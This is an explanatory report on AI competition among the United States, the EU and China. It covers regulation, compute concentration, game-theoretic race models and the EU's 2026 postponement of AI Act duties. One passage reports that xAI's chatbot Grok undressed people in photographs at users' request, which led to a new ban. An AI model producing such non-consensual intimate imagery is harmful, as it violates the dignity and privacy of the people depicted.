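# The AI race among the United States, the European Union and China: its effects on regulation, development speed and international tension

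## The three powers, and what race, concentration and tension mean here

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, governments or developers act faster, or accept more risk, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. The European Union builds few of them, but it is one of the world's richest markets and has the most extensive AI law of the three, so American and Chinese firms have to take its rules into account. Analysts have written about such a race since the mid-2010s. It intensified in late 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October and the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

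### The three jurisdictions

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The president acts by executive order, and the states fill much of the gap. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a two-part University of Turku comparison of the three regimes up to April 2026, counts nearly 40 states that pursued AI legislation in 2025. California matters most, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there and its law SB 53 requires them to take steps to reduce risk. The White House wants Congress to override many state AI laws, a step known as preemption. The main American makers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable at the time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 presents light regulation as a means of "ensuring American AI dominance", a phrase highlighted in the second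 part of the Turku comparison.

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt them. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk, forbids a few, and places extra duties on the makers of very large models, under the supervision of an AI Office inside the Commission. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) explains that those duties begin at 10^25 operations of training compute. (Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.) Our World in Data, a statistics website, gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than ninety times the threshold. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Because the EU's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is comparatively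 small, the strictest rules for models fall mostly on foreign companies. The EU's stated aims are to protect fundamental rights and to become "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". These aims have been hard to combine, and in 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act. The Commission has also proposed a law to address a shortage of computing capacity and dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

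China's lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which writes most AI rules jointly with other departments; seven of them issued the 2023 measures on generative AI. China has no general AI statute, but an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, effective from January 2026, brought AI into national law for the first time, with state support for research and a demand for stronger risk assessment. The process is less centralised than it looks from outside because mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks all help shape the drafts, as Chun and colleagues point out. Leading developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance, Z.ai and MiniMax. Many of their models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the best are months behind the best American models. Since 2017 the government has aimed publicly to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation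 by 2030. Officials pair that goal with "security", which for them includes social stability.

### Two questions that need different evidence

The first question is whether competition among the three powers weakens the rules on AI and speeds up its development. The second is whether the concentration of advanced AI in one country, or a few, makes conflict between states more likely. Evidence on one doesn't settle the other, though people often use it that way. American limits on chip exports, for instance, are good evidence of coercion between states, but they don't show whether a developer in California or Hangzhou has to test its models. People still cite them as proof that the race is making AI less safe.

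The two answers may even conflict. A close contest gives each side a reason to hurry and to regulate its own firms lightly. A lopsided contest relieves the leader of some of that pressure but can frighten the state that has fallen behind.

Answering the first question also requires a measure of regulatory stringency, which here means how much the rules in force demand of AI developers and users. Stringency depends on the text of the rules, when they apply and how they are enforced. A government that delays the start of a law by a year without changing its text has therefore lowered stringency for that year.

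### Regulatory competition

Firms can choose where to train models, where to sell them and where to put their staff, so each government has to weigh the protection a strict rule offers against the business it might drive away. Theorists of this regulatory competition have made two opposite predictions.

In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions weaken their rules one after another to avoid losing business or technological position. Suppose one country drops a testing requirement and developers hint that they will move there. Its neighbour would have kept the same requirement if everyone else had, but now drops it too. Both end up with weaker rules than they wanted, and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

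The Brussels effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. It happens when firms that want to sell in the EU follow its rules everywhere, or when other states copy them. A company that has to meet a strict standard for some 450 million Europeans may find it cheaper to apply that standard to all its customers than to make two products.

Which of these happens depends on costs. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two law scholars and a computer scientist, model the decisions of governments and companies as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If some evade, the government either steps up enforcement, perhaps by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies that find enforcement too costly can leave the market, as Google did in China rather than follow its censorship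 laws.

When many countries regulate AI at once, they may accept one another's differences, harmonise their rules, follow the strictest large market, or split into separate markets with separate products. Lancieri and colleagues think the Brussels effect is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which states insist on their own rules where the stakes seem highest, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate elsewhere when it benefits them. They note that Apple changed its chargers worldwide after the EU made USB-C compulsory, but that Apple and Meta have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The contrast makes sense because a second type of charging port requires a second production line, while a software company can switch a feature off for European users at little cost. This reasoning should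 hold less well for rules on how developers train a model, because training a frontier model is so expensive that developers want to avoid doing it twice.

This reflects a trade-off that Lancieri (2025) develops with the same co-authors in *AI regulation*. If governments tolerate arbitrage, letting firms shift their activity to wherever the rules are lightest, strict rules lose much of their force, but if governments prevent it, markets fragment and everyone loses economies of scale. Clubs of like-minded countries could be a compromise, though Lancieri and the co-authors expect high stakes and divergent interests to push states towards isolation.

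The same scholars give a large role to regulatory capture, in which firms influence a regulator to serve their own interests. Capture complicates any test of the race to the bottom, because it can produce equally weak rules even without a foreign rival.

The Brussels effect is just as easy to overcount. Chun and colleagues describe a *de jure* version, in which other states write EU rules into their own law, and give the Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 as an example. But that act predates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, so the EU's older directive of 1995 is a likelier model. It is also hard to tell whether the EU influenced other governments' rules on labelling AI-generated content. The EU, China and various American states have all adopted or proposed such labels, but China's requirement took effect in September 2025, before the EU's did. Chinese officials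 may have read the EU's text, which was already law, or convincing fakes may have worried everyone at about the same time.

### Who holds the models, the compute and the chips

Concentration is the degree to which one or a few states, or firms under their jurisdiction, hold frontier models, compute or the chip supply. A country can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

The usual way to compare countries' AI models is to count "notable" releases, which the research group Epoch AI picks by hand for qualities such as record performance or heavy citation. Using that list, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5 and Europe with 2. One of the two European models is British, so the EU has only one. OpenAI alone had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. This count makes the countries behind the United States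 look stronger than they are, because a minor release counts as much as the best model and a model with authors in two countries counts for both. Training compute shows a larger American lead, with the seven highest estimates all belonging to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. However, Our World in Data cautions that about half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

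The newest compute figures come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade data show roughly where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but it relies on weaker ones, partly because of export controls.

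Ownership gives somewhat different numbers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of these is the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Measured against the AI Index's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the median would raise China's share to about 9%, close to the customs figure, and the full range would put it anywhere from roughly 7% to 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), working from data on verified computing clusters, treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. The very largest sites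 are harder to miss, and China has three of the top 60, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

Europe's share is even less certain. The *Compute Forecast* from the Europe 2031 scenario project assumes roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. These figures cover Europe, not just the EU.

Chip supply is the most concentrated of all, and much of it lies outside the three powers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three bottlenecks in production: advanced logic wafers, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers, while South Korean firms make most of the memory. The EU's one major strength in chip supply is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest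 circuits. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most AI chips. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

A factory on a country's soil does not by itself give that country's government power over other countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a firm has its headquarters from where production happens, and warn that neither alone establishes government control. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland, for example, occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms occupy one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. American power over chips made in Taiwan rests as much on a legal claim as on geography, because US export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Those rules make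 this stage of production a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that one state can close to others.

### Four levels of tension

Tension here means hostile behaviour between states. Its mildest form is the threat. In August 2025 President Trump warned countries with digital taxes or regulations that he would raise tariffs on their exports and restrict their access to American chips. Economic coercion is more severe because it does actual damage. Since 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced chips through export controls, which ban the sale of specified goods abroad or require a licence for it. However, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China.

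Sabotage and cyberattack are a step above coercion, and armed force is a step above them. The clearest precedents for attacks on a rival's technology come from nuclear programmes. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad.

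The grading matters because a claim that AI concentration "raises the risk of conflict" could be true for export bans but not for air strikes. States can coerce each other economically for decades without using military force.

The security dilemma is the usual explanation of how they might climb from one level to the next. Steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither intends harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition rather well, because the same data centre can help design drugs or look for flaws in a foreign power grid, and a satellite photograph will not show which it is doing. It is much less clear whether AI makes attack easier than defence, since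 the tools that find software flaws for attackers also find them for the people who fix them. Chip controls can also seem defensive to one side and offensive to the other. Washington sees them as a precaution against Chinese military use of AI, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to hold China down and a good reason to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

### Does the word "race" describe the facts?

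Some scholars think the word "race" does damage. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI was not an arms race in the usual sense, because spending on it was a small part of defence budgets and AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. He still saw a security dilemma, in which fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to field systems they had not tested properly. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University found little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and worried that Americans who kept saying it was would help to start such a race.

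If a race consists in acting out of fear of a rival, a race can exist even if both men are right about the facts of their time. A government that hurries because it has misjudged its rival is still racing, even if no one else is. Counting chips or models therefore cannot settle whether there is a race, because that depends on why people decided as they did.

### Telling race pressure from coincidence

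Motives are hard to observe, but three checks help: whether pressure from a rival came before the change, whether the decision-makers cited it, and what else could explain the change. Timing is the easiest to check. If a ministry had drafted the weaker rule before the rival acted, the rival's action cannot have caused the draft.

Statements made at the time by ministers, legislators and executives are more informative, but they are less reliable than they look. People who already wanted lighter rules can use "China will win" as an argument for them, and a government under real pressure may prefer not to admit it.

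The last step, usually the hardest, is to look for other explanations. A rule may have been loosened because of domestic lobbying, a change of government or a lack of readiness. When the EU proposed its delay, for example, the European standards bodies were behind schedule on the technical standards that companies would need to follow. Competition between companies in the same country may be enough to speed up development, even without a foreign rival. The United States and China were also in conflict over Taiwan and trade long before language models became a concern, so a hostile step between them can't be attributed to AI merely because it involved chips.

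## What models of technology races predict about speed and safety

A formal model can show how governments and developers would behave if fear of a rival were driving them, which tells an observer what to look for. It cannot show why a particular government loosened a particular rule. Most models of AI competition derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can skimp on precautions to get there sooner. A team can be a company or a state, and later authors have adapted the model to both.

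### How a lead buys safety

Every team starts with a capability between 0 and some maximum, then picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Capability minus safety gives the team's score, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore reduce speed one for one, so skipping 0.2 of them offsets a rival's 0.2 lead in capability.

After that, only the winner's safety level matters. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

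Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.8, and one team has a small lead of 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can concede and expect a payoff of 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. It can also win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.3. Because winning is worth more to the laggard, the leader has to cut its safety too. The undercutting stops when the leader reaches 0.25. The laggard would then have to go down to 0.05 to overtake, which is worth no more to it than conceding (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). The leader wins at a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

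With a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.75 by the same calculation, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can take every precaution without tempting the laggard to overtake. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead.

The safety argument for a large lead is that concentrating advanced AI in one place reduces corner-cutting there. That concentration may still alarm everyone else.

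### When it is better not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled how the risk changes with what teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, teams take risks whenever they are close, which happens more often.

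The ranking of public and private knowledge can reverse. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only up to 0.5, so that skill matters little, public knowledge gives 67% and private knowledge gives 78%.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two in the first example, the risks rise from 0%, 33% and 42% to 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner among many teams is then unlikely to be a weak team that took more risks.

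All of this assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states in which luck also affects the outcome. It defines a race's decisiveness as the degree to which a small advantage determines the winner, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to bring victory. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge makes the race safer until decisiveness passes 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning, and more dangerous after that. The original warning about information therefore applies mainly to races near the finish, or to fields where everyone knows how to turn resources into progress. Frontier AI may be becoming such a field, since developers can now forecast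 fairly well how much extra compute will improve their models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile forces, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the prediction that a state will take risks if it thinks it is weak but doesn't know its rival's strength. But the example shows a faster build-up and gives little evidence about precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case of a small gap with a capable leader, which is odd, given that South Africa built six bombs while the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

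Newer models support openness more strongly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either outcome is stable. In the restrained outcome, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result for firms that would stop only if their rivals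 stopped. If they can't monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to quit.

The two views of information are compatible. In the 2013 model, each team decides once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten it. In the newer models, the players keep watching and responding to each other, and seeing the rival makes restraint possible. Relations between governments look more like the newer models.

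### The laggard who might still win

In the basic model, the laggard never builds anything dangerous and affects the outcome only because the leader fears being overtaken. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows the laggard to build something dangerous too, which complicates the case for a large lead.

In the model, two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in each round. In any round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (once it has reached the second level) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can use it safely. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which is less than 1.

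In one example, deploying technology at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster each time, and deploying it one level below carries a 1% risk. A laggard that catches up can therefore use technology as powerful as its old best at about a tenth of the risk. If it badly wants to win and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working, it takes the greater risk while behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is only moderate, or the cruder technology has almost no chance of working, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

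In this model, a very long lead is fairly safe, since risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind for cutting corners to help. A moderate lead over a hostile rival that still has a chance is more worrying.

Stafford and colleagues also find in the same paper that safety research can make a disaster more likely. With enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries a risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader waits too. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy, making an eventual disaster more likely. These results are for the least risky stable outcome in each case, so real states could do worse.

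There is a little experimental evidence that falling behind leads competitors to take more risks. Domingos and Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a game in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step at a cost, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 steps and adds to its risk of a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models, which play more extreme strategies than people do. Both experiments are weak evidence about governments, because neither the people nor the models had to answer to a parliament or run a laboratory.

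A gap between the leader and the laggard can also make a pact possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up one line of development. When the rewards of winning are high, such a pact works only if the gap is moderate.

### How close the finish line seems

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a safety rule would help. Unsafe developers in their model work *s* times as fast as safe ones but run a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy whichever strategy has been most successful.

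In a model where the finish is near, the final prize is far larger than any income earned along the way. If every developer is unsafe, the prize arrives *s* times as fast but is lost with probability *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, a rule requiring safety helps, because all the developers would be better off safe but become unsafe without it. A rule is unnecessary above 0.78, where developers choose to be safe anyway, and harmful to them below 0.33, where the lost speed outweighs the added safety. The range in which a rule helps widens as the number of competitors grows.

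When the end of the race is far away, the income from each round matters more than the prize for winning, and safe behaviour spreads under a much wider range of conditions without regulation. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which a regulator should encourage more risk-taking.

Those thresholds are not suitable as advice on frontier AI, because "welfare" in this model is the average payoff of the developers and excludes everyone outside the race. A one-in-three chance of losing its investment may be a reasonable gamble for a company, but the same chance of a public disaster is much harder to justify. Counting the public would lower the lower threshold considerably. The point about timing is more useful, because developers and ministers who believe that the decisive breakthrough is close have more reason to cut corners, whether or not they are right.

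### Governments as players

In all these models, the competitors choose their own level of safety. One can treat a government that regulates its developers as choosing for them, but few models include governments that take each other into account when writing rules. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for instance, the regulator sets minimum safety levels but is not a player in the game.

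*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to superintelligence or "pause". If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state develops more slowly but can still win, and its win carries no such risk, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. Each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning.

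For a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give thresholds for the ratio of a catastrophe's perceived harm to the perceived benefit of winning. If the two states are level, racing is the only stable outcome when this ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a lead of 0.2 on their scale, it wins 88% of the time when both behave alike. The leader then pauses whatever the other does once the ratio passes about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6.

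Between those two values, the leader is careful and the laggard isn't, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". By the same formulas, the laggard wins only about 38% of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% when both race. The lead therefore still makes the world safer, but it also makes a joint pause harder to reach for states only moderately worried about catastrophe, since two equal states could have agreed on one at a ratio of 2 or 3.

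In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), unlike in older models, the follower learns from the leader. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leading country. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. A leading government can therefore pause for longer than the six-month gap suggests before it loses its lead.

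Gan also finds that a government can make its own country safer while making the world more dangerous. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. This is the most careful version so far of the claim that domestic rules backfire if a rival keeps racing. The result depends on Gan's assumptions that the follower races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The other main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

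A joint pause works better, but only for a time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier. In the example, the agreement holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The lead helps here too, because it gives each side time to react.

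### A country's lead is not a company's lead

In the basic formula, the leading team's room for safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, wherever the two are based. Today both are American companies. A long American lead over China therefore does little to ease the pressure on a Californian developer whose closest competitor is nearby, unless the government holds both to the same rule.

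Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast laboratories in one country would go without foreign rivals. Two laboratories take 28 months to get from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in every field, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three take 18 months, with a 75% chance, and four take 15 months, with an 81% chance. A common limit on research for three laboratories would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. The figures for three racing laboratories are inputs taken from the same scenario, so the comparison between cases is more informative than the individual figures. The model does show that domestic rivalry can produce a full-speed race without competition from China. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that dividing a fixed pool of resources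 among more firms moves money from safety to speed.

Modellers who treat each state as a single player usually justify it by saying that only two states have enough computing power to matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this simplification but acknowledges that private companies may also be players. The simplification is a serious weakness in the argument about leads, because concentration in one country has different effects from concentration in one laboratory, and the models that recommend a large lead are mostly about concentration in one laboratory.

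The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced systems may coexist. If they do, losing does less damage, which should make everyone more careful. But the runner-up also goes on to build its own system, so its precautions affect safety too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, states with strong enmity take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. A careful leader can protect others from a careless rival that arrives eight months later only by using those months well.

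The trade-off between speed and safety is real but not fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. But safety research can also help development. Training models on human ratings, which helped make ChatGPT usable, came partly out of safety research. Competition can also slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes hold back to learn from their rivals' first experiments.

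### What would count against these models

If leaders tested less as their lead grew, or took more precautions as a rival closed in, that would be evidence against the basic model. The pauses at American laboratories in 2026, when Chinese developers were only months behind, seem at first to be an example of the second. The pauses also test how much followers depend on the leader. If Chinese progress continued at the same pace during them, the 81% figure is too high.

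According to Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard that catches up should become more careful. If it keeps deploying systems it barely understands, their explanation for its earlier risk-taking is wrong. Han and colleagues expect developers to cut fewer corners when they think the prize is decades away, so evidence that developers cut just as many would count against their model.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard never pauses while the leader races, because anything that would persuade the laggard to stop would persuade the leader sooner. Europe is hard to reconcile with this result, since it has the AI Act but only a handful of AI models. The easiest explanation is that Europe was too far behind to be racing at all. But in that case its rules should have stayed strict for as long as European leaders believed this, and should have come under pressure once they began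 to believe that Europe could still catch up.

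## The European Union delays its AI Act, 2025–2026

By early 2025 European leaders were saying that Europe could still catch up in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that February that the AI race was far from over. In July 2026 the EU postponed the largest part of its AI Act, days before it was due to apply. This timing fits the idea that the hope of catching up put pressure on the rules, but the EU had other reasons to delay, and the final law does not mention a race.

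### What the Act requires

The AI Act sets four levels of risk and bans the practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, according to the European Commission's official outline, *AI Act*. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Some stand alone, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or rates borrowers. Others are safety components of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Makers of high-risk systems must check the training data, document how the system works, provide for human oversight and show that it is accurate and robust. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems carry no duties.

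The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies must document these models, and they must also assess and reduce serious risks from any model above the compute threshold. Only these rules directly govern how companies develop frontier models. Postponing the high-risk rules doesn't let anyone train a more powerful model sooner, because those rules cover what people use AI for.

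The duties for high-risk systems depend on technical standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and European standards bodies have to work out what that means for a given kind of system. The law presumes that a company following an official standard complies. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the law itself, and the regulator may disagree with its interpretation.

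### From the Draghi report to the Omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness* at the Commission's request. He warned that Europe was losing to the United States and China in innovation, including AI, partly because of its accumulated regulations. The Commission launched a programme to simplify EU law in February 2025. In April it published the AI Continent plan, in which it promised more computing power, data and training. It kept the AI Act and offered companies help in complying with it.

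That summer the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled it out within days. In September Draghi said the EU should pause the high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks better. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once.

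Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started once the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates instead. Parliament passed the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

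### What changed and what did not

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved some dates and left others alone.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
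| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | none | December 2026 |

The delay will have a permanent effect on some systems. If a company puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could avoid rules that would have covered it under the old timetable. Companies revise software often, so this exemption probably matters most for physical products with stable designs.

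The law also lightens several duties. Companies must now take steps to help their staff understand AI well enough, but no longer have to ensure that they do. All small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before, and somewhat larger companies get some of the relief that small ones already had. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

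The European Commission proposed dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. It also proposed ending the duty to register systems that companies used in high-risk fields but had judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept both duties, but weakened the first and shortened the registration form.

The Omnibus kept the main requirements for high-risk systems and the rules on general-purpose models. Several large companies and associations, especially non-European ones, had asked the Commission to revise the threshold for the strictest model rules, but the Omnibus did not change it. The Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned.

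The Act became stricter in two respects. It now bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse of this kind. Lawmakers added it after an outcry in early 2026 over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had undressed people in photographs at users' request. The AI Office also gained sole oversight of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Most of the companies concerned are American.

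### Why the EU delayed the rules

According to the final law, the rules were delayed mainly because the standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time, which would have made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The passages explaining the changes do not name China or the United States.

The official reasons are credible. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission assumed that many of the standards could be ready within three to four years, by 2025 at the latest, but they were not. The EU has also postponed rules for similar reasons in fields without any AI race. In 2023 it gave makers of medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet new safety rules, largely because there were too few approved bodies to inspect them.

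Late standards explain only part of the changes. They have little to do with the relief for mid-sized companies or the narrower definition of a safety component. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the rules will not apply until December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier. The Act also allows the Commission to issue its own specifications where standards are missing, but the Commission had not done so by the time it asked for the delay.

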